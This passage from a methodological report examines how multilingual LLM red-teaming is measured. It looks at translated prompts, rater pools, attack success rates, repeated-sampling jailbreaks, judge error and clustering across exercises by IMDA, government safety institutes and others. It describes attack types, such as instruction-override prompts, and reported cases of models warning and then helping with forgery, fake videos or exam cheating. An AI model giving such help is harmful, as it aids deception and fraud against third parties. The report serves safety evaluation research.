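Adaptation goes further than translation by replacing foreign details with local ones. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) used it to study how well models write in 47 language varieties. Researchers at Meta wrote English templates with gaps for a country, nationality or holiday, and native speakers translated them and filled the gaps. One template asks how a guest might help a host family prepare for a holiday and what the preparations symbolise. If the Swedish version is about Midsummer and the Korean one about Lunar New Year, a model might do better in Swedish simply because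 its training data included more about Midsummer.

The same would happen in a safety test. A request for help with forging a US driving licence might become, in Hindi, a request for help with forging an Indian identity card. The Hindi prompt is more realistic than a literal translation, but the model's information about Indian cards may be poorer, which would make its answer less harmful. The attack success rate would then be lower in Hindi even if the model's safeguards were equally strong in both languages.

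Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references, but they acknowledge that equivalence between languages would be hard to achieve even if someone rewrote every prompt. As a compromise, the evaluators for Malay suggested first agreeing on a list of verbs and nouns with matching connotations in every language, then adding the local details. That would probably have caught the "forge" problem, but analysts would still need statistical tests to establish whether two versions are equally difficult.

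### Writing new prompts

Prompts that people write from scratch in their own language avoid translation. Whitehouse and colleagues accept that such prompts would capture native ways of speaking better than their templates, but they kept the templates so that the prompts would cover the same content in all 47 language varieties.

*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), a report by the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes an exercise that relied on local writers instead. IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries to Singapore in November 2024. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online that December. They posed as ordinary users and tried to get the models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in a regional language.

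Participants from each country first chose the biases that mattered most there. India's list included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. A Hindi prompt about caste has no obvious Korean counterpart, so the nine countries were in effect running nine different tests. They also didn't all test the same models, because IMDA assigned each country three of the four, depending largely on which languages each model supported.

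The standard for harm was also local. IMDA recommends consulting people in each country so that the threshold in the annotators' guide matches what society there expects. This makes each verdict more meaningful in that country, but annotators in two countries could disagree about the same response without either making a mistake.

One of the challenge's main results is that regional-language prompts made up 69.4% of the successes and English prompts 30.6%. These are shares of successes, and calculating success rates would also require the number of attempts in each language. IMDA takes the shares as an indication that safeguards are weaker outside English, while noting that the participants' language skills also played a part. The annotators accepted 1,335 successes from the in-person event. If the percentages apply to those, about 927 were in regional languages and 408 in English. If people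 had made 4,000 attempts in regional languages and 1,000 in English, the success rates would be 23% and 41%, and English would have the weaker safeguards.

The scoring system influenced the results too. The organisers rewarded single-message attacks because these are easier to turn into automated benchmarks. Participants needed only one message for 86.1% of their successes, which may reflect this incentive as well as how easy stereotypes are to provoke.

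### Who rates for a vendor

Whitehouse and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a vendor's raters work. The vendor supplied three annotators for each of the 47 language varieties, and Meta hired an expert for 43 of them. The vendor recruited people from places where the language is in everyday use whenever it could, checked their identity and location, and required them to pass a fluency test.

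Meta's researchers trained the experts in live sessions and answered their questions two or three times a week, while the vendor's annotators had one session a week and also learned from a video, clarification documents and quizzes that the vendor had prepared. If those documents misinterpret a borderline case, every annotator who reads them may make the same mistake, and the vendor's agreement figures would not reveal it.

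"Three annotators per language" probably means three people per item, since the study had between 429 and 530 annotators for each of the four qualities it measured, or about nine to eleven per language. A client who receives ratings from "the Korean team" in March and again in June may therefore be getting the work of different people, who could differ in how severely they rate.

The annotators graded responses from 1 to 5 and reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, with averages for individual languages between 0.79 and 0.85. These values are high, but about 20% of the paired ratings were at least two grades apart. With the squared distances that are usual for numerical scores, that much disagreement would limit alpha to about 0.72, given the grades' standard deviation of 1.20. The reported alpha therefore probably uses a different distance measure, or covers different data from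 the 20% figure. A small language model also reached an alpha of 0.81 against the human grades while picking the same grade only 35% of the time, so a high alpha here doesn't mean that one rater could replace another.

The client's instructions can matter as much as the choice of vendor. In a pilot in five languages they spoke themselves, the researchers struggled to agree with each other. After they revised the prompts and guidelines and improved the software, the share of ratings within one grade of each other rose from 75% to 84% in those languages, though it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Two vendors working from different versions of a client's guidelines could easily differ by as much.

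MENLO measures the quality of a model's writing, which can conflict with safety. In one published example, a Danish user asks how to read tiny notes on their wrist during an exam. A response that refused to help with cheating got a grade of 2, while one that gave tips, such as placing the notes where they can be read without attracting attention, got a 4. A safety rater would probably reverse those grades. A vendor's experience in rating language quality is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a safety project.

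Meta compared the vendor's ratings with those of hired experts to find systematic errors. This is the closest any of these projects came to comparing two pools of raters on the same task. Meta, the government institutes, IMDA and Unbabel/TransPerfect never gave two vendors the same task, so their results can't show how much two vendors would differ.

Pandeiro and colleagues relied on fewer raters. A second annotator reviewed about 10% of the responses, or roughly 17 for each model and language. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both annotators chose by the number at least one of them chose. When the choice was between "appropriate" and "not appropriate", agreement ranged from 0.67 to 1 and was higher in English than in Portuguese. For finer categories, such as whether the model had recognised a harmful request, it ranged from 0.36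 to 0.74.

The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, and most responses in this study were appropriate. Two annotators who assigned the two labels at random, in the proportions found for each model and language, would match between 63% and 90% of the time. The lowest index, 0.67, means that the annotators gave matching verdicts on between 67% and 80% of the responses, depending on how the researchers averaged it. Where the index was lowest, the annotators may have agreed no more often than chance would predict.

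### When each language has its own raters

In the joint exercise, differences between languages are difficult to separate from differences between raters, because each institute rated only one to three languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, and sent the responses to the other institutes with an annotation guide. A full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 tried to make the model ignore its instructions. The rest dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The exercise required more than 6,000 new translations, by Vij and colleagues' count.

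In every language, the raters judged over 80% of one model's responses acceptable, and over 60% of the other's. Acceptability was generally slightly higher in English. The researchers made spot checks, but they warn that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking.

| Language | Institute | Raters | Responses in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Canada | One | 50% for one model, 3% for the other |
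| Farsi | Canada | One | 35% for one model |
| Telugu | Canada | One | Over 75% for one model |
| Japanese | Japan | Number not given | 62% on one dataset, for some models |
| Korean | South Korea | Four | Not given |

If the failure rate is ten percentage points higher in Telugu than in English, the model's safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, the translation may have made the prompts seem more innocent, or the Telugu rater may be stricter than the English ones. Any combination of these could produce the gap. The exercise could not separate these factors, which statisticians call confounded, because each language had one translation and one pool of raters. Hiring more Telugu raters would not help if Telugu raters as a group were stricter than the English ones.

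Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems. This tested whether the computing environment made a difference, but provided no information about the raters.

The institutes seem to have interpreted the shared guide differently. Models often warned the user that a request was illegal and then helped anyway. The French evaluators treated this as a failure when a model explained how to remove an anti-theft tag from a shirt. But the Cantonese annotator accepted a response that gave a warning and then useful details on making fake videos of a public figure. The annotator had doubts but believed the guide required accepting it.

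Even within the South Korean institute, the four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and sometimes the same person reached a different verdict on a second reading. The raters could also see which model had produced a response and how an automated judge had rated it, so their verdicts were not fully independent. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future.

The languages also had different mixes of prompts. The Cantonese set had only 148, on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi set had 248. Neither included the attempts to override instructions, which succeeded most often in the exercise as a whole. If a model responds acceptably to 50% of those attempts and 90% of everything else, it scores 76% on the full set but 90% on a set without them. Vij and colleagues say that languages with partial translations may be missing from their headline figures.

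Finally, a model can look safe because its responses are incompetent. The Telugu annotator marked many responses harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In one case, a model garbled the names of a Japanese student and his school, then refused to share private information about the misnamed student. By contrast, Pandeiro and colleagues' safety score deducts a point for hallucinated, incomplete or wrong-language responses. A vendor using their score and an institute using the joint exercise's rules could draw opposite conclusions about a model whose responses are harmless but incoherent.

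### Testing the institutes' own defence

Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from genuine differences in content, and they attribute the rest to the evaluators' subjectivity. They do not break down the figure or explain who sorted the mismatches or how.

A partial check using the South Korean results supports the general claim. In the attempts to override instructions, the evaluators found 127 cases in which the model had responded differently in the two languages and 19 in which the raters had judged differently. Differences in content account for 87% of these 146 mismatches.

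But mismatches in opposite directions cancel out, so the comparison between languages depends on the net gap. Of the 127 differences in content, 98 made Korean look less safe and 29 made English look less safe, a net 69 against Korean. All 19 differences between raters also made Korean look less safe. These 19 were 13% of the mismatches but 22% of the net gap of 88. If these counts cover both models' responses to all 251 prompts, the attack success rate was about 17.5 percentage points higher in Korean than in English, and would have been about 13.7 points higher without the differences between raters.

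Other institutes also described cases where the English rater was more lenient. The French and English responses to a question about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French annotator thought a reader could act on them. When a response repeated a secret password by accident, the Chinese evaluator counted the attack as a success, but the English evaluator did not. If these single examples are typical, some of the apparent advantage of English comes from more lenient raters.

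Responses in two languages can also really differ in content without a difference in safeguards. The Malay response to "copy" differed from the English response to "forge", but the translator had changed the request. The Canadian evaluators thought most of the differences in Telugu arose because the models had misunderstood the prompts. This is a weakness of the models, but a developer would fix it with better Telugu training, not necessarily stronger safety training.

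Some differences may also be random, because the main results come from a single run in each language. The organisers ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, and considered the results sufficiently consistent. It would be more useful to know how often two English runs lead to different verdicts. If that happened on 5% of the prompts, random variation alone could explain a 5% mismatch rate between English and another language. In Cantonese, the mismatches were equally likely to favour either language, as expected if most of them were random.

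The list of mismatches is also incomplete. If a model gives a harmless response in English and a harmful one in Farsi, but the Farsi rater is lenient and accepts both, the verdicts match, so the case is left off the list and nobody examines it.

So the 80% figure is plausible and is good evidence that the raters did not cause most of the mismatches, but it doesn't show that 80% of the gap between two languages comes from the models' safeguards.

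### Hong Kong prompts and Canadian law

The Cantonese results show that even the applicable law can depend on who rates the responses. People speak Cantonese in southern China, Hong Kong, Macau, Southeast Asia and many emigrant communities. Canada's institute wrote its prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong, in traditional characters, with local versions of names and copyright terms. But it judged the responses by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

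This made some of the prompts invalid. One concerned the copyright in *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. Copyright in Canada then lasted 50 years after an author's death, so his work had been free to use there since 1 January 2016. A model that recited the whole poem would not have infringed copyright there, so the prompt no longer tested what its author intended.

Hong Kong also has a 50-year term, so a rater there would probably have reached the same verdict. But in France copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A French rater could correctly fail a response that a Canadian rater should pass, even if both read it in the same language.

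A single prompt makes little difference to a success rate, but questions about blasphemy, gambling or defamation have the same problem. If one vendor recruits Cantonese speakers in Toronto and another recruits them in Hong Kong, their raters may judge these questions differently. The evaluators advised future exercises to consider regional and cultural context when choosing prompts. A client could also name the jurisdiction in the harm policy, because the language doesn't determine which jurisdiction applies.

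### Comparing models within a language

The same exercises provide better evidence about differences between models. In Kiswahili, the two models in the joint exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. Both received the same translated prompts, and Kenya's institute rated both sets of responses. A strict rater or a weak translation would have affected both models, so neither can easily explain such a large difference. But the raters knew which model was which, and that could have influenced their ratings.

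The Portuguese study allows a similar comparison because all five models received the same prompts in both languages. Four of them were versions of TowerLLM, the company's own model for translation work. The table shows the share of responses the annotator considered appropriate.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 87.7% | 0.8 |
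| Vesuvius 3.0 | 77.4% | 75.5% | 1.9 |
| Vesuvius 4.0 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 6.1 |
| Sugarloaf 3.1 | 94.5% | 88.0% | 6.6 |
| Sugarloaf 4.0 | 90.3% | 79.4% | 10.9 |

GPT-4o's results barely changed in Portuguese, while Sugarloaf 4.0's fell by 10.9 points. More provocative translations or stricter rating should have lowered all five models' results by roughly similar amounts, so the difference suggests that some of the models really are less safe in Portuguese. Pandeiro and colleagues offer a shortage of Portuguese training data as a possible reason.

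With only about 165 responses per model in each language, the evidence is not strong. The 95% interval for Sugarloaf 4.0's fall runs from about 3 to 19 points, and the contrast with GPT-4o could be due to chance. GPT-4o had also translated the prompts. Its own Portuguese may have been easier for it to interpret than for the other models, which could have helped it recognise harmful requests.

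## How differences between pools distort the success rate

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. For an attack success rate, the estimand depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, what resources they have, and how the analyst combines their attempts.

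A hypothetical medical trial shows what goes wrong when the first condition fails. If researchers compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, the new treatment would tend to look better even if it did nothing, and enrolling more patients would not correct this.

Two vendors can meet both conditions without following identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that comparing toxic speech in English and French in Canada requires one definition that covers both languages, but different test materials for each. Identical procedures can also make a comparison unfair, as when a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions and then uses the same benchmark to compare it with the old model. For a client with an English vendor and a Korean vendor, it is therefore more important that both use the same definition of harm than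 that they follow the same script.

### Different numbers of tries

Even with a shared definition, one vendor may allow its attackers more tries at each goal than another. If a goal counts as met when any try works, a 1% chance of success on each try becomes 1 − 0.99^*K* over *K* tries, which is 9.6% for ten tries and 39.5% for fifty. A vendor that allows one try and a vendor that allows fifty could therefore report 1% and 39.5% for the same model, even with equally skilled attackers and perfect raters.

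Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They took the 160 prompts from the study by Chu and colleagues and, without using any attack technique, sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with the model set to answer more randomly than usual. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, whereas Chu's team had reported 31% for the same model with a single try. The best of the 17 attack techniques in Chu's study reached 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different automated judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent skill in such results may come from repeated attempts.

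The formula above cannot reliably convert an average one-try success rate into a fifty-try rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that some goals are much easier than others, and the average over all goals does not show this spread. Each row of this table has the same average success rate for a single try.

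| How the goals differ | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| One goal in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| One goal in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes a prompt's text succeeded less often than a rival method when both had one try per goal, but more often when both had fifteen.

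Feng's team estimates the spread from the results of individual tries. From 100 tries per goal, their method predicts the success rate for 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (another passage in the paper gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But they assume that every try at a goal is independent and has the same chance of success. That assumption may suit software that repeats an attack automatically, but a human attacker learns from each refusal, so the fifth try may be much better than the first.

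Published rates often leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

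Papers that use the same term may not measure the same thing either. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves, while the GPTFuzzer paper, which presents an automated attack tool, uses it for the success rate of the single best variant. Suppose an attack has two variants, and each works on a different 30 of 100 goals. The "Top-1" rate is 60% by Chu's definition and 30% by GPTFuzzer's.

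The goals can also differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a model a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech, then concluding that it is worse at one subject. Rates for two topics are easier to compare if the goals are drawn from users' requests to a deployed model, because each rate then describes how often the model fails in use. Few vendors are likely to have access to users' conversations.

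### Different errors by raters

Suppose now that two vendors have the same estimand, with the same goals and one try each. Their rates can still differ because of the raters. Let *a* be the true success rate. The raters catch a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real failures, and wrongly flag a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the safe responses. The flagged responses are the real failures they catch plus the safe responses they flag by mistake, so the rate they report is, on average,

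TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

In a hypothetical test, a model really fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, so *a* is 10%. Vendor A's raters have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. They catch 95 of the real failures and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 safe responses, so A reports 18.5%. Vendor B's raters have a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02. They catch 70 failures and wrongly flag 18 safe responses, so B reports 8.8%.

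The client would see A report more than twice B's failure rate. B's figure is closer to the truth, even though its raters missed 30 of the 100 real failures. Their 18 false alarms partly offset those misses in the total. A developer who wanted to fix as many failures as possible would get more of them from A, along with 90 false alarms.

The distortion also depends on how safe the model is:

| True success rate | Vendor A reports | Vendor B reports |
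|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 36.0% |

If pool A tests a model with a true attack success rate of 1% and pool B tests one with a true rate of 10%, A reports 10.9% and B reports 8.8%, so the model that fails ten times as often looks safer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the same kind of reversal between two attack methods when a judge makes different errors on each method's responses.

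*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses an equivalent formula and concludes that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. However, an imperfect judge's raw rate is also unbiased at the one true rate where its misses and false alarms cancel. That rate is 6.25% for B and about 67% for A, but nobody can know in advance that a model has that rate.

Checking each vendor's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In the example, A's raters are right on 90.5% of the transcripts and B's on 95.2%, and a client might accept either. Chouldechova and colleagues give a starker case, in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems that both truly fail half the time, yet the expected success rates are 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

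*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found a real difference like the one between A and B, but in software judges. On the same responses, a classifier built for the task flagged too many, while general language models acting as judges missed too many, so their success rates differed systematically. No published trial seems to have measured both kinds of error for two human vendors on the same transcripts, so how much real vendors differ is unknown.

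Rater errors are even more damaging when attackers have many tries, because each try is another chance for a false alarm. Vendor B's raters wrongly flag only 2% of safe responses, but if their mistakes are independent and attackers get fifty tries per goal, B would report success on 64% of the goals for a model that never gives an unsafe response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes a case with automated judges in which an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

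### Agreement inside each vendor

The client might not notice this distortion from either vendor's agreement figures. If the raters' errors are independent, two of A's raters agree on 83% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.43, and two of B's agree on 92%, with a kappa of 0.52. Both kappas would count as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

But a vendor's raters all receive the same training, so their errors probably overlap. In the extreme case, all of A's raters flag the same 185 transcripts and all of B's flag the same 88. Kappa is then 1 among each vendor's own raters, but A and B still disagree on at least 97 of the 1,000 transcripts, and the kappa between them can't exceed about 0.60.

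If three raters judged each transcript and their errors were independent, majority voting would lower A's rate from 18.5% to 12.4% and B's from 8.8% to 7.9%, removing about half of the gap. If the raters all made the same errors, voting would change nothing, so a vendor whose raters agree almost perfectly may gain very little from paying for three of them.

Repeated ratings of the same item by one language model are an extreme case of shared error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that, on one dataset, ten such ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Ratings by human colleagues presumably have fewer errors in common than repeated ratings by one model.

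### The "common law" experiment

In *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues tested what happens when separate groups each work towards high agreement. Twelve researchers, all co-authors of the study, formed six pairs, and each pair stood in for a research group. They scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions, such as "the amount of information conveyed by an output" for information content.

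The first two pairs scored 50 replies independently, then discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes in a recorded video call. They rescored the same replies in a different order, and repeated this until their average weighted kappa reached 0.7. Then they started on 50 new replies. Agreement dropped at first, because the new replies raised new questions, but both pairs reached 0.7 again on the second pass. The other four pairs also discussed their scores, but moved on to new replies every time, and none reached 0.7. At the end, each researcher scored 400 replies, and each pair wrote down its guidelines.

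The study is named after legal systems in which judges decide cases by precedent, so different countries end up with different laws. The pairs likewise arrived at different standards. Group 1 scored information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 considered its length and factual accuracy. Groups 3 and 6 looked for new information in the reply alone, so a short, generic reply got a low score. Groups 4 and 5 also read the earlier conversation and could give the same reply a higher score. The shared definition allowed all of these approaches.

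As a result, agreement was generally higher within pairs than between them. One researcher in Group 5 had kappas of 0.01 to 0.09 on information content with the four members of Groups 3 and 6, but 0.39 with a member of Group 4. The groups agreed better on appropriateness, apparently because they had all asked whether the reply made sense in the conversation.

Lee and colleagues then gave each group's written guidelines to workers on Mechanical Turk, who rated the same 400 replies. The table shows the average kappas between workers.

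| Guidelines used by the two workers | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Group 1's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both Group 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| The same guidelines, from Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, from Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that workers agreed more when they shared guidelines, but the evidence is mixed. For information content, workers using Group 1's guidelines agreed with each other less than they agreed with Group 2's workers. Among the other groups, most of the difference comes from Group 4, whose workers had a kappa of 0.54. The average for Groups 3, 5 and 6 was 0.23, about the same as between groups. Group 4's workers may have agreed more because their guidelines consisted largely of if-then rules,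 such as one for scoring a reply that makes sense but adds nothing new.

The workers' results also cast doubt on entry tests. To qualify, a worker had to reach an average kappa of more than 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. The three people who qualified for Group 1 then had a kappa of 0.09 with each other on information content. A vendor that admits only raters who pass such a test could also find that they agree poorly with each other.

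The experiment was about the quality of English conversation, and the researchers were not professional annotators, so it doesn't show how much safety raters would diverge. But safety raters face similar choices. In the joint exercise by government institutes, the French evaluators failed a response that gave a warning and then helped, while the Cantonese annotator passed a response that did the same. Two vendors could each settle that question in their first week and apply their own answer consistently, without either knowing what the other had decided.

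### A thousand attempts from twenty attackers

Large numbers of attempts can make a difference between vendors look more certain than it is. One attacker's attempts tend to be similar, and statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. If each attacker makes *m* attempts, and the correlation between two attempts by the same attacker is ρ, the variance of the success rate is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor of

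1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect. Suppose 20 attackers make 50 attempts each and the correlation ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 1,000 attempts carry only as much information as about 170 independent ones. With an average success rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the attackers' long-run success rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which seems quite plausible for a crowd of mixed ability.

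Suppose two vendors each run such an exercise and report success rates of 20% and 25%. If the analyst treats the attempts as independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points, and the second vendor's attackers appear to have done better. After the correction, the interval runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the gap could easily be due to which attackers each vendor hired.

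More attempts from the same people hardly help. If the 20 attackers made 100 attempts each, the 2,000 attempts would be worth about 183 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 over 100 attackers, with ten attempts each, would be worth about 526. (The formula assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts. In a crowd where a few people write most of the attacks, the loss is greater.)

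Analysts can also calculate the uncertainty from the results themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how often results in the same cluster fall on the same side of the overall average. On three tests of reading or mathematics, he found that clustered errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary standard errors.

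The middle figure is the most relevant to language vendors. It comes from a test with 250 mathematics questions, each translated into several languages, for 2,500 in all. A hard question tends to be hard in every language, so its versions form a cluster. By Miller's figures, the 2,500 questions gave an overall score about as precise as 700 independent ones would. A red-teaming client who translates 250 prompts into ten languages shouldn't treat the results as 2,500 independent tests when estimating an overall success rate.

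Even clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. The clusters in that paper are language models, but the same problem would arise with 20 attackers.

Kaur goes further for attackers who adapt. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last response, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would require someone else to start over without knowing what the first expert had learned. By that standard, many impressive-looking exercises would have a sample size below ten.

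### Comparing models within one pool

Comparisons between two models can still be valid despite many of these problems if the same pool attacks and rates both. Suppose a developer halves a model's true success rate, from 10% to 5%. Vendor A's rate would fall from 18.5% to 14.3%, and vendor B's from 8.8% to 5.4%. Both vendors would correctly report an improvement, even though their rates for each model differ widely. If the error rates stay the same, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it has the right sign as long as the raters do better than chance.

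The size of the improvement is less reliable. The developer removed 50% of the failures, but A's figures show a reduction of only 23% and B's show 39%. False alarms are counted both before and after the change, which makes the improvement look smaller.

The models' ranking can also change if raters make different errors on each model. Suppose the safer model writes long, dramatic refusals, and A's raters wrongly flag 15% of its safe responses instead of 10%. A would then report 19% for the safer model and 18.5% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that two automated judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as a judge reversed the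 order, with 64% and 36%.

The common-law experiment shows that human groups can differ in the same way. Each group scored replies from nine chatbot versions and one human. The table shows GPT-3's average score in each group and its rank among these ten sources.

| Group | Appropriateness | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.42 (1st) | 3.90 (9th) |
| 2 | 3.95 (2nd) | 3.33 (7th) |
| 3 | 4.75 (1st) | 2.77 (joint last) |
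| 4 | 4.54 (1st) | 4.31 (1st) |
| 5 | 4.49 (1st) | 4.20 (4th) |
| 6 | 4.56 (1st) | 2.56 (9th) |

The groups gave different scores for appropriateness, but almost all of them ranked GPT-3 first. For information content, GPT-3 came first in one group and near the bottom in three others, because the groups were scoring different things. Some of the averages may rest on few replies, so small differences in rank mean little. A ranking from a single pool depends on how its raters understand what they are rating, and a second pool with a different understanding could produce the opposite ranking just as consistently.

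When the criterion is clear, using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends averaging the differences between the models on each prompt. A prompt that is easy to exploit tends to raise both models' success rates, so its difficulty largely cancels out. If the two sets of results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. (Miller's worked example has it falling by a third, but his formula gives a half.) Two vendors who write their own prompts can't make this calculation because they have no prompts in common.

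## Controls while the data are collected

A client can limit many of these distortions during data collection, and some only then, because later analysis cannot recover ratings that nobody collected. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports how often publications on manually annotated language data mention such controls. Of these publications, 26% mention selecting annotators by their qualifications, 22% running a pilot study, 18% setting a qualification test, and 9% mixing in control questions. Actual use may be higher, because some dataset makers probably used controls without reporting them.

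### A written policy with decided cases

The harm policy comes first because most later controls depend on it. It should include decisions on borderline cases, such as whether a model fails if it writes fiction containing stereotypes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people curating red-teaming prompts had to make judgement calls without clear guidance.

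In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much detailed guidelines help. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
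| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. Annotators given only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion, so they probably relied on their own views too.

A client who looked only at the overall rate of "hateful" labels could have missed the detailed guidelines' effect on agreement. The formula for Fleiss' kappa implies that the less common label made up about 20% of the ratings without these guidelines and about 17% with them. If that label was "hateful" in every group, the guidelines hardly changed how many posts the annotators called hateful, but greatly increased their agreement on which ones.

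Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write and apply. Their writers must know both the subject and the material, and raters need training and enough time per item to look things up. The guidelines can also become very long. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021.

No policy covers every case, so the client will have to rule on new ones while the data are collected. If the client rules in the third week that stereotypes in fiction count as failures, the ratings from the first two weeks follow a different policy. Every rating should carry the policy's version number, so that someone can find and rerate the earlier transcripts that the ruling affects.

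The client can also ask raters to record which clause they applied, to show where disputes arise. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes two problems with an earlier project on antisemitism that required both a clause and a label. The extra entry increased the workload, and annotators could choose the label first and then look for a clause to justify it.

### The rater's own view or a rule

The client also has to decide whether raters should give their own view or apply the policy. Röttger and colleagues call these the descriptive and prescriptive approaches, and consider neither better in general. A developer needs raters' own views to learn how people will react to a model, but to learn whether the model breaks its policy, the developer needs raters to apply that policy even if they disagree with it.

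Collecting opinions properly takes many raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which Sap and colleagues obtained toxicity ratings from 641 people for only 15 texts.

Applying a rule takes fewer raters, but whoever chooses the rule may overlook the people the harm affects. Raters' own biases may also persist. In a study that Röttger and colleagues cite, targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it.

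In STAR, a Google DeepMind exercise, Weidinger and colleagues asked raters whether the chatbot had broken a specific rule, and reminded them to judge the chatbot and not the user. They also invited raters to draw on their feelings, lived experience and personal beliefs when explaining a rating, and told some of them which demographic group's perspective to take. The combination suits an exercise meant to give targeted groups a voice, but it makes the agreement figures harder to interpret, because a disagreement could come from a mistake about the rule or from a difference in experience.

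### Qualification tests

A qualification test excludes people who can't or won't follow the policy. *MultiProSE* (2025) describes one used for its dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion. Candidates attended informal meetings about the guidelines and then labelled 100 texts. They could start work only if they scored above 70% on both sentiment and emotion.

If 80% of the transcripts in a screening test are safe, a candidate who calls everything safe will score 80% and might pass without any skill. Separate pass marks for harmful and safe transcripts would prevent this.

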